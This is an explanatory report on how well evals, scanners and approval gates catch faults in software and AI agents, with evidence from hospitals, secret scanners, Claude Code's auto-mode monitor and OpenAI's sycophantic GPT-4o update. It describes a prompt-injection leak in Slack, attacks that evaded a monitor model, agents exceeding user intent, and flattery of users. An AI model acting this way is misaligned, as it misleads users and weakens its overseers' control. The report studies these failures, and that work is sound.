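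Reliability may also improve more slowly than average scores. *Key Findings*, by the SAgE research team at Princeton University, compares agents on a set of general research questions and a simulated airline service desk. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The team found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but Kelly and colleagues found that a company's larger models were generally more reliable, with some exceptions. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since a model that fails a task every time is consistent but not reliable.

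The Princeton team also found that agents cope well with technical faults, which seems to contradict the ThinkingBox result that most failures involved a tool error. The two groups probably tested different kinds of error. An agent can try again if a tool briefly stops responding, but it needs a different plan if the admin panel rejects a request because the employee already has access.

### What 300 trials without a failure can rule out

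Suppose the refund agent completes 300 trials without paying an improper refund. As in the earlier example of the repaired prompt, this rules out failure rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The agent could still pay anywhere from none to about 10,000 improper refunds in a million similar conversations.

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or approximately 3/n. To show that there would be fewer than 100 improper refunds in a million conversations, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. By contrast, a static analyser that has a rule for a fault checks code that runs once in a million conversations as closely as code that runs in every one.

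The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the company ran 30 tasks ten times each, and certain kinds of request made the agent fail every time, the ten runs of each task would count as one trial. The trials would then rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent.

A company is much more likely to find a rare failure if it tests the situations in which it expects trouble. Suppose one customer in 1,000 keeps asking after the agent has refused a refund, and the agent gives in to a fifth of these customers. That is 200 improper refunds in a million conversations. If the company ran 300 trials that resembled ordinary conversations, it would have only a 6 percent chance of seeing at least one improper refund. If it ran 20 trials in which the simulated customer keeps asking, the chance would be 99 percent.

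But somebody has to think of the persistent customer before the company can test for one. The 20 trials also can't show how much the fault matters, because that depends on how many real customers keep asking. The company needs records of live conversations to count those customers.

### Customers, data and permissions that the test leaves out

Simulated customers tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. In ThinkingBox, the same model played every customer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it always cooperated, never changed its goal and gave only correct information. They also left out tasks with more than one defensible resolution, so the tests provide little evidence about cases where a person would have to use judgement.

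Real customers also phrase the same request in many ways. The Princeton team found that some models were much more sensitive than others to superficial changes in wording. Serious violations had become rarer in recent models, but the most common kind was an incorrect charge or refund, which the shop's eval is supposed to prevent.

An agent's success in one kind of work is a poor predictor of its success in another. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69 percent of the retail tasks but only 8 percent of the car insurance tasks. Opus 5 did better on both, but its completion rate still ranged from 81 percent in retail to 50 percent in hotel booking. A company that starts using its shop agent for insurance claims therefore needs new tests, even if the prompt is unchanged.

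A CI gate runs when somebody submits a change, but an agent's behaviour can change even when nobody does. An administrator might give it access to another folder, or a stranger might send it a document that contains instructions. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, recommends listing with each test the changes that require someone to rerun it, including changes to the model, the access rules and the way the system takes in documents.

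In one of Kota's tests, the tester puts a harmless invented code word in a private document and an instruction in a public one, then asks the assistant a question likely to bring up both. The code word must not appear anywhere it could leak, including links and tool calls. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated this kind of leak in Slack, where a message in a public channel could make the AI assistant put private information into a link. Slack issued a fix and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

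Kota's approach deals with changes that the company knows about. It is less useful if an outside supplier alters the model or one of the tools without notice. The company would then have to run its tests on a schedule as well as after its own changes.

### How often tested agents fail later

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed businesses several times in 2026 about AI systems that passed internal tests and later failed. In June, half of the 157 respondents said an agent or AI feature had passed these tests and then caused a failure that affected customers, according to *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*. One in four said this had happened more than once. All the respondents worked at companies with at least 100 employees.

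*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 61 percent of the August respondents whose organisations test before deployment had experienced at least one such failure in the previous 12 months. The survey had 140 respondents in all, including some whose organisations don't use autonomous agents. In July, the share reporting such a failure was just under half.

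In October, 42 percent of respondents who test said that testing had missed failures, and Kota adds that about half of those reached customers. If this means half of the 42 percent, about one testing organisation in five had a failure that customers saw, compared with three in five in August. Kota gives no sample size for October, and puts the rate across the surveys at roughly 42 to 52 percent, a range that excludes the August result.

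Agents are unlikely to have improved that much in two months. The surveys had different questions and different respondents, all of whom chose to take part. People who have just dealt with an embarrassing failure may be especially willing to answer questions about one. The share of respondents who make the final decision on AI purchases also rose, from 44 percent in July to 53 percent in August. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

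More seriously, the surveys don't compare organisations that test with similar ones that don't. A company is probably more likely to test an agent that handles payments than one that summarises meetings. A company that tests could therefore have more failures that customers see than one that doesn't, even if its tests prevent most of the failures it would otherwise have. The respondents also reported what the tests had missed, but not how many faults the tests had caught.

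The surveys count organisations rather than releases, which makes testing look worse. If a company releases 50 changes in a year and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a failure for customers, the chance of at least one failure is 64 percent. The August result could therefore occur even if 98 percent of tested releases cause no failure for customers.

Kota also reports that the 24 percent of October respondents who let agents change live systems without human review had far more failures that testing had missed. Human review may have prevented some failures at the other organisations. But companies that skip it may also use more agents and release changes more often, which would give them more failures even with human review.

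People's confidence in evals cannot replace this missing evidence. In June, only 5 percent of respondents fully trusted automated evals, according to Machine Learning Times. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share had nearly tripled by July, although the rate of failures after passing an eval had not changed. Most of the increase came from organisations that had not yet had such a failure.

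A company could record the eval score of every change it releases, then check whether changes with lower scores caused more failures. But if the company blocks every low-scoring change, it won't learn how those changes would have performed. To find out, it would have to release some of them, perhaps to a few customers and only where a mistake would do little harm.

### Building tests from live failures

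Respondents to the June survey most often complained that evals match real-world results poorly. One remedy is to take eval tasks from real use. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on actual failures, which a team can find in its bug reports and support messages. It argues that a small set is enough early in development, when each change tends to have a large effect. A mature agent needs a larger set, as the earlier example of 50 tasks and a doubled failure rate shows.

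Tests based only on complaints can lead developers to overcorrect. If every simulated customer wants an undeserved refund, the developers may produce an agent that refuses everyone. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app. The team wrote some tasks that required a search, such as finding the weather, and others that the model should answer from what it already knew, such as who founded Apple. The team had to revise both the prompts and the evaluation many times to get the balance right.

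Developers also can't make a test from a live failure until someone has experienced that failure. In the case described earlier, OpenAI limited the harm by letting some of its own staff use the model first. A company without many suitable staff can instead release the agent to a small share of its customers.

A limited release can provide far more trials than a simulation. If the shop has a million conversations a year and gives the new agent 1 percent of them, the agent handles 10,000 conversations with real customers and live data. The model is also less likely to behave differently because it has detected a test. At the rate of 200 improper refunds per million conversations, the shop should expect about two in those 10,000. That is a small loss for a shop, but the same number of errors could be unacceptable for an agent that gives medical advice.

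The shop still has to find those two refunds. Test designers write down the correct result for each task, but nobody has done so for a live conversation, which Anthropic lists as a weakness of monitoring a system in use. Customers who receive money they aren't owed rarely complain, and the ThinkingBox trials showed that the agent's own messages may give no sign of a problem either. The shop would therefore have to compare the refunds in its database with its refund policy.

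## How false alarms lead people to ignore a check

Most changes to a program or an agent contain no serious fault, so even a fairly accurate check can raise more false alarms than real ones. People who see many false alarms may start dismissing the real ones too, a tendency known as alert fatigue. Alert fatigue is hard to measure because dismissing an alarm is often the right decision. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have studied doctors' responses to computer warnings for more than 20 years, and from a 2026 experiment with an AI programming agent.

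### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, and 10 of them contain a serious fault. An early check that catches 80 percent of serious faults flags 8 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 sound changes, which is about 50. Only about one in seven alarms is therefore correct.

If p is the share of changes that are faulty, r is the check's recall and f is the share of sound changes that it wrongly flags, then

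precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The table shows the results for the same check when faults are more common or rarer.

| Faulty changes per 1,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |

As a team learns to avoid serious faults, it moves down the rows of the table, and its developers have less reason to believe an alarm. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, finding one real fault takes a little over an hour in the middle row and more than ten hours in the bottom row.

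Catching more faults hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. If the check found all 10 faults in the middle row, about one alarm in six would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half the alarms to be real, the check could flag only 0.8 percent of sound changes. To meet Google's limit of 10 percent useless warnings, it would have to flag less than 0.1 percent.

Running a check on every change instead of every release can make the problem much worse. For example, an agent eval might wrongly fail 5 percent of the time, however many changes it covers, and the team using it might release after every 50 changes. Over 1,000 changes, a team that runs the eval only at release runs it 20 times and should expect about one false alarm at most. A team that runs it on every change should expect about 50. A smaller share of the alarms would also be real, because a single change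 is much less likely to contain a fault than a batch of 50. If 10 faults were scattered at random and the eval caught them all, about 8 of the 20 releases would contain at least one fault, and roughly nine in ten alarms at release would be real, compared with about one in six if the eval ran on every change.

### Why developers stop using analysers

Most of the evidence from software comes from asking developers what they dislike. In *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration*, Wadhams, Reinhold and Izurieta (2024) list the usual complaints about static analysis tools as frequent false alarms, unhelpful messages, a lack of suggested fixes and poor support for automatic builds. They also summarize interviews by Johnson and colleagues, in which developers' reasons for not using static analysis included slow feedback and badly presented results. They cite a later comparison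 of 46 tools, which found that many developers quickly abandon a tool that disrupts their work or gives them too little visual guidance.

False alarms are only one of several reasons people ignore a tool. This fits Facebook's experience with Infer, where the fix rate rose even though the warnings were no more accurate than before.

Wadhams and colleagues built a system that opens a ticket in developers' existing issue tracker for each finding. It marks the findings it has reported so that the next scan doesn't create duplicate tickets. The developers who tried it liked it, but that doesn't show whether they fixed more faults. Hospital data are better evidence of how much repeated warnings matter.

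### Warnings about prescriptions

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the system compares the order with the patient's record. It may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug, or that the drug interacts badly with another one. The doctor can change the order or override the warning.

Doctors override most drug safety warnings from prescribing software. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates from 49 to 96 percent. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drug interactions. The combined override rate was 79.8 percent, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55 to 96 percent.

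Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is overload, where people get too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert as they get used to it. The researchers analysed 326,000 drug warnings and 1.27 million reminders (about things like vaccinations and screening tests) sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York.

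The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders. Acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a rate of 20 percent would become 14 percent. It was also 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug warnings, which left little room for the rate to fall further.

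These results support the overload explanation, but they come from comparing clinicians, not from changing the number of alerts. The researchers adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had, though other differences could remain. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on alert volume.

Clinicians may also override repeated reminders partly for good reason. They overrode 88 percent of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it. A reminder that was wrong for a patient in March is probably still wrong in June, and a clinician who dismisses it again may be remembering the first decision.

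Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation when they followed six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients had been getting vaccinated elsewhere. However, they cite a randomised study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. So people may get used to some alerts, but six reminders are too few to show which ones.

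If overload is the main problem, giving an old warning a new colour or sound won't help much. A software team would do better to show developers only the warnings their latest change introduced, as Facebook did.

Warnings can also come too early. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Similarly, a scanner that checks code as a developer types may flag a missing safety check that she was going to add two lines later.

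### When dismissing a warning is correct

A doctor may know that a patient has safely taken the same two drugs together for years, or may already plan to order extra blood tests, but the computer often doesn't have this information. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates at a group of primary care practices, and judged 68 percent of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. In the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the share of mistaken overrides ranged from 3 percent to over 90 percent across studies.

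Most potential drug interactions never harm the patient. Baysari, Li and colleagues reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from five Australian hospitals for *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* and found 37,229 potential interactions. Only 200 of these, or 0.5 percent, caused harm. If a system had warned about every potential interaction, doctors would have received about 186 warnings for each case of harm.

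Two of the five hospitals introduced electronic records with interaction warnings, and the other three introduced records without the warnings. The warnings made no significant difference to harm or to the rate of clinically relevant interactions. There could have been too few cases of harm to detect a difference, but almost half of the patients had clinically relevant interactions, so a large effect on those should have been visible.

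A high override rate can mean that doctors are tired of warnings, that the warnings are poor, or both. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one included a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They recommend looking for a large, lasting fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline. They also describe a study in which drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of mistaken overrides but not the highest override rate. Tired doctors would probably dismiss all kinds of warning about equally often, so these doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions.

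A software company has the same difficulty interpreting dismissed warnings. It could ask an experienced engineer to review a random sample of them, or plant warnings about known faults and see whether people act on them. Anthropic planted dangerous commands to test how carefully people supervise an AI agent.

### Approving what an agent does

In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the figure as 97 percent.

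Like high override rates, high approval rates don't prove fatigue, since most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Users did reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands because a plan is a bigger decision, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no actual effect.

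Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. These rejection rates are close to the measure Ray and colleagues recommend, because every approval in the test was a mistake.

Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the mistakes, however, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have been used to clicking through such requests at work. Others may not have understood the commands or cared what happened to code that wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own projects might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check.

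The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let it work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

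That could be a sensible way to use limited attention, although stepping in afterwards is too late if the agent has already deleted a database. Anthropic notes, in an account reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may just have been users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions.

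### Evals that fail by chance

Developers of agents also get false alarms from their evals, partly because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. If each eval suite wrongly fails 5 percent of sound changes, and the suites' errors are independent, then 64 percent of sound changes will fail at least one of 20 suites (1 − 0.95^20).

If each of the 1,000 changes in the first example had to pass all 20 suites, the suites would block about 635 of the 990 sound changes and about 9 of the 10 faulty ones. Developers would soon learn that a failure is usually a false alarm. Suites that share a simulated customer or a grader may fail together, which would block fewer changes but make each false alarm more convincing.

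A common remedy is to rerun a failed suite and block the change only if it fails again. If the two runs are independent, each suite then wrongly blocks 0.25 percent of sound changes, and all 20 together block about 5 percent. But the second run gives a faulty agent another chance to pass. If a real fault makes a suite fail 80 percent of the time, both runs will fail only 64 percent of the time.

Counting a failure only if it happens twice in a row is most likely to miss faults that appear occasionally. An agent that pays an improper refund in a quarter of its runs would do so twice in a row only about 6 percent of the time. It is safer to run more trials from the start and compare the agent's failure rate with its usual rate. As the earlier example with 500 trials showed, this can reduce both false alarms and missed faults, but it costs ten times as much.

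More trials don't help if the eval itself is wrong. Anthropic describes how a task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark could require an agent to write a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests looked in only one place. An agent that saved the script elsewhere would fail however many times it ran. If a leading model never passes a task, Anthropic suggests treating the task as probably broken and writing a reference solution to confirm that it can be solved. But a developer who assumes that every such task is broken will also discard some that expose a real weakness.

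### Fewer warnings and ranked warnings

One way to reduce false alarms is to switch off the rules that produce most of them. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after it removed irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists becoming more attentive or changing their behaviour at all. If they overrode 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86 percent.

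A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units gives better evidence, because it measured what patients received. The units introduced warnings tailored to intensive care that covered only high-risk drug combinations. According to *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations*, the number of these combinations given to patients, relative to the number of drugs administered, fell by 12 percent. Only five of the units had interaction warnings before the trial, so the result combines the effect of better warnings with the effect of having warnings. It also doesn't show how many patients avoided harm.

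Removing a rule means missing any real faults it would have found. Ray and colleagues caution that making warnings more specific can cause dangerous misses. Whether removing rules is worthwhile depends on the share of faults that people fix, which is recall multiplied by the fix rate. If cutting rules lowers recall from 80 to 60 percent, the fix rate has to rise by more than a third, for example from 30 percent to more than 40 percent, for more faults to be fixed overall.

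Managers may also have personal reasons to keep bad warnings. Baysari said in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that the research team had trouble finding hospitals willing to leave interaction warnings off, because everyone assumed they worked. She also said that if something goes wrong after a warning, the clinician who dismissed it gets the blame. A software manager who switches off a scanner rule could likewise be blamed for the next fault of that type, but probably wouldn't be blamed for the hours developers spend on false alarms if the rule stays on.

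Ranking warnings keeps all of them but makes some harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often alerts at each of three levels led a specialist hospital to intercept a prescription.

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
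| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The percentages don't show how much the ranking itself changed people's behaviour, because the hospital reserved the highest level for the problems it considered most serious, which people might have acted on anyway. But reminders, the lowest level, made up 42 percent of the alerts and had almost no effect, so downgrading an alert to a reminder was nearly the same as switching it off. Drugs prescribed for the wrong condition were more likely to get through because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders. If a scanner ranks a dangerous fault as minor, developers will probably ignore it too.

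### Letting a model sort the alarms

A company can also use a model to screen alarms. Claude Code's auto mode does this for permission requests. It automatically allows some safe actions, such as reading a file, and sends riskier ones to a model that checks them in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons more carefully about any action the first stage flags and makes the final decision.

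Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

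If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would produce about 850 false alarms and catch 9 of the 10. The two stages together would produce about 40 false alarms and catch 8. By adding the second stage, the company would avoid more than 800 false alarms but miss roughly one more dangerous action.

The remaining false alarms also interrupt the user less than they would with human review. When the model blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer route, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the experiment with the paid testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

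Developers can reduce the misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks that got past the model, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. On a set of attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved model caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms increased.

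In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the action as risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude might overwrite the code's shared history. Because a careful person could ask what the user meant, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its experiment suggests that many reviewers will approve the wrong command.

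## How often developers and companies override a failed check

A check keeps a fault from reaching users only if nobody overrides it. At one large software company, developers overrode about half of the blocks triggered when a scanner detected a suspected password, and more than a third of those surveyed said the scanner had been right. Much less is known about overrides at AI companies. OpenAI's rules let its chief executive overrule the company's safety advisers, but don't require the company to publish how often this happens.

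### Ignoring a warning and overriding a gate

Overrides are easier to count than ignored warnings, although some forms of override leave very little evidence. If a developer carries on working after an analyser prints a warning, nobody can tell whether she disagreed with it or never read it. A gate, however, blocks her change until she fixes the problem or bypasses the check.

| Form of override | What the person does | Evidence left behind |
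|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a rule | Adds a comment telling the analyser to skip a line or file | The comment, which stays in the code |
| Skipping a local check | Tells her own computer not to run it | Usually none |
| Merging with administrator rights | Accepts a change although its tests failed | An entry in the server's records |
| Accepting a risk | Signs a statement that the release may go ahead | A document, which may be confidential |

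Overrides are hardest to count when developers skip a check on their own computers. Git, the program most developers use to record changes, can run a check before it saves a change, but a developer can skip the check by adding `--no-verify` to the command. The saved change then looks the same as any other, so a company that relies on the check has to repeat it on a server.

### A company that counted its overrides

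Passwords and digital keys left in code are among the strongest cases for an early check. Programs use these secrets to log in to other services, and developers sometimes leave one in the code. If a scanner finds it before the developer submits the change, she can just remove it. Once she submits the change, everyone with access to the code can read the secret, and the project's history keeps a copy even if she deletes the line. The company then has to clean the history, cancel the secret and issue a new one.

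*Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) studied such a scanner at an unnamed American software company with more than 1,000 developers. Between June 2019 and May 2020, developers submitted code about 18 million times. When the scanner found a likely secret, it blocked the submission. The developer could then remove the secret, abandon the submission, or bypass the block by adding a special piece of text.

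| Response to the block | Warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the suspected secret | 37,000 | 26.2% |
| Abandoned the submission | 32,000 | 22.4% |
| Bypassed the block once | 63,000 | 44.2% |
| Bypassed it permanently | 10,000 | 7.2% |

Developers overrode 73,000 warnings, which was 51.4 percent of the warnings but only about four per 1,000 submissions. An override rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of warnings or of submissions.

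Many of these overrides were harmless. The researchers sent a survey to 451 developers who had bypassed a warning in the previous week, and 113 replied. Fifty said the scanner had flagged something that wasn't a secret, and seven said the suspected secret was already in the code. But 41 said the secret was real. Of these, 16 had since removed it, 9 intended to, and 16 did not intend to. The last group included people whose secret protected only a test system, so not all of these leaks were dangerous.

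The two sets of figures give a rough estimate of how often developers overrode a correct block. If 41 in 113 bypasses involved a real secret, then for every 100 warnings, developers bypassed about 19 that were correct. They removed or withheld the suspected secret in another 49. If all 49 were real, developers bypassed the block for about 28 percent of real secrets (19 out of 68). If some were false alarms, the rate was higher.

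This estimate could easily be off because three-quarters of the developers didn't reply and the survey counted each person once, although 20 percent of the developers who received warnings made 85 percent of the bypasses. If the 28 percent figure is about right, a scanner that detects 80 percent of real secrets would keep about 58 percent of them out of the code.

The company also used other scanners to keep track of the secrets that developers had let through, and teams had to replace any exposed secret by a deadline. Rahman and colleagues recommend this kind of second check. Because they studied only the first scanner, their figures don't show how many secrets stayed exposed.

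### GitHub's block on passwords and keys

GitHub has a similar gate, called push protection, for the code it hosts. According to GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations*, anyone who can change a project's code can, by default, bypass the block by selecting one of three reasons. They can say that the secret is for testing, that it is a false alarm, or that they will fix it later. GitHub opens a security alert if they choose the last reason and records the alert as already closed if they choose either of the others.

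A developer in a hurry has some incentive to call a real secret a false alarm, because an open alert may mean more work later. To discourage this, GitHub emails the project's administrators about every bypass and lets them audit the reasons (GitHub, *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories*, 2023). A second version of the block protects individual users when they submit code to any public project. Bypassing this version creates no alert unless the project has its own protection switched on (GitHub, *About push protection*).

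Organisations can see how often their developers bypass the block and which reasons they give, according to GitHub's *Push protection metrics*. GitHub's *Secret pattern data* describes a breakdown of bypass and false alarm rates by type of secret. GitHub does not appear to have published these figures for its whole platform, or the number of leaked secrets that remain usable.

The 51 percent from Rahman and colleagues' study is a poor guide to GitHub's overall override rate. False alarms were the most common reason for an override in that study, and GitHub blocks only types of secret that it can recognise with few false alarms. Its overall rate may well be lower, but a larger share of its overrides could involve real secrets.

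### Suppressed warnings

When a developer suppresses a warning in the code, the suppression can remain after the reason for it is gone. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 open-source Python projects that used the analyser Pylint, or about one for every 900 lines of code. The number in a project generally grew over time, but occasionally dropped when developers deleted a lot of code or cleaned up old suppressions.

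The researchers then examined ten of the projects more closely and found that 952 of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions (50.8 percent) no longer hid any warning. In some cases, a developer had fixed the code but left the comment in place. In 99 cases, Pylint's developers had renamed the rule, and the comment still used the old name. The share of suppressions that hid nothing ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another.

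In 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 cases where a suppression later hid new warnings, probably without the developer intending it. Six of these suppressions had hidden nothing before. In one project, a comment at the top of a file originally hid 3 warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program and at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the person who later changed the file was not the one who had added the suppression.

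Hu and colleagues counted hidden warnings rather than confirmed faults, and many Pylint rules concern naming and style. Their results show how an override can spread to code nobody has assessed, but not how many failures this causes. Developers can limit the spread by suppressing one line instead of a whole file. Of the 59 cases, 34 came from whole-file suppressions and only 4 from single-line ones.

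Studies differ somewhat on why developers suppress warnings. Hu and colleagues found that false alarms were the most common reason, at 34 percent of those recorded, but more than half of the recorded reasons came from student projects in Java and JavaScript. In the Python projects, 31 percent of the reasons were false alarms, and 49 percent were decisions not to act on a warning the developer accepted as correct. Most of those decisions were about coding style. In 13 percent of cases, the developer thought the repair would take too much work for too little benefit.

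*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) searched 1,425 Java projects and also concluded that false alarms accounted for only a small share of suppressions. Unlike Hu and colleagues, it included suppressions in separate configuration files, where one entry can switch off a rule for the whole project. Both studies suggest that developers would still override many warnings from a perfectly accurate analyser.

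Neither study gives an override rate comparable to the one for secrets, because neither counts how many warnings developers saw and fixed. Developers on a project with 500 suppressions may have ignored almost every warning, or they may have fixed 10,000 others.

### What changes the rate

Half of the developers surveyed in Rahman and colleagues' study had bypassed a false alarm or a warning about old code, so the scanner's precision matters. The effort of removing a secret also seems to matter. Developers who removed a suspected secret submitted their code an average of 6.6 times before the scanner accepted it, compared with 2.6 times for those who used a one-time bypass. A few extreme cases raised these averages, but they suggest that many developers try to comply and then give up. Developers bypassed about 58 percent of warnings in files that store keys and about 45 percent in documents,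 where a secret is probably easier to delete.

The evidence about deadlines is weaker. Rahman and colleagues list lack of time among the reasons for bypassing the scanner, but their survey offered deadlines as an answer only to the nine people who still planned to remove a real secret. An override under time pressure can be sensible. GitHub gives the example of a developer who has to repair a service that is down and can deal with the exposed secret afterwards. It then matters whether anyone makes her do so.

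A company can also change who decides whether to override a failed check. With GitHub's delegated bypass, a developer has to ask a chosen group of reviewers for permission. GitHub's *Metrics for push protection bypass requests* (2024) describes a page that counts these requests by outcome and shows the average time to review them. If reviewers approve nearly everything, they may be no more careful than the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If they take two days to answer, developers have a reason to look for a way around the review.

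If developers must give a reason for overriding a check, a reviewer can later check that reason. Microsoft (2025) changed its C++ analyser to keep better track of suppressions and the justifications for them. But people may not give their real reasons if they expect blame. In early trials of Rahman and colleagues' survey, some developers worried that they would be blamed for security faults, so the researchers made the final version anonymous. Developers may therefore give "false alarm" as a reason more often in a company's official record, which has their names on it, than in an anonymous survey.

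None of this shows how much any one rule would lower the bypass rate. To find out, a company could require a second person to approve bypasses in a random half of its projects, then compare how many real secrets remained exposed in each half a month later. Counting only bypasses would be misleading, because developers might avoid the new rule by hiding secrets from the scanner.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

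In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later explained its decision to release the update in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

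The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. OpenAI followed its usual practice of testing such changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, earlier tests of each change could not have revealed the fault, because only the combination caused it.

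Before release, the combined model went through several kinds of check. Automated evals of its skills and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. However, the test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. People often like agreeable answers, so a sycophantic model could score well.

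Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step they called "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no eval for it.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update when the numbers were good. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

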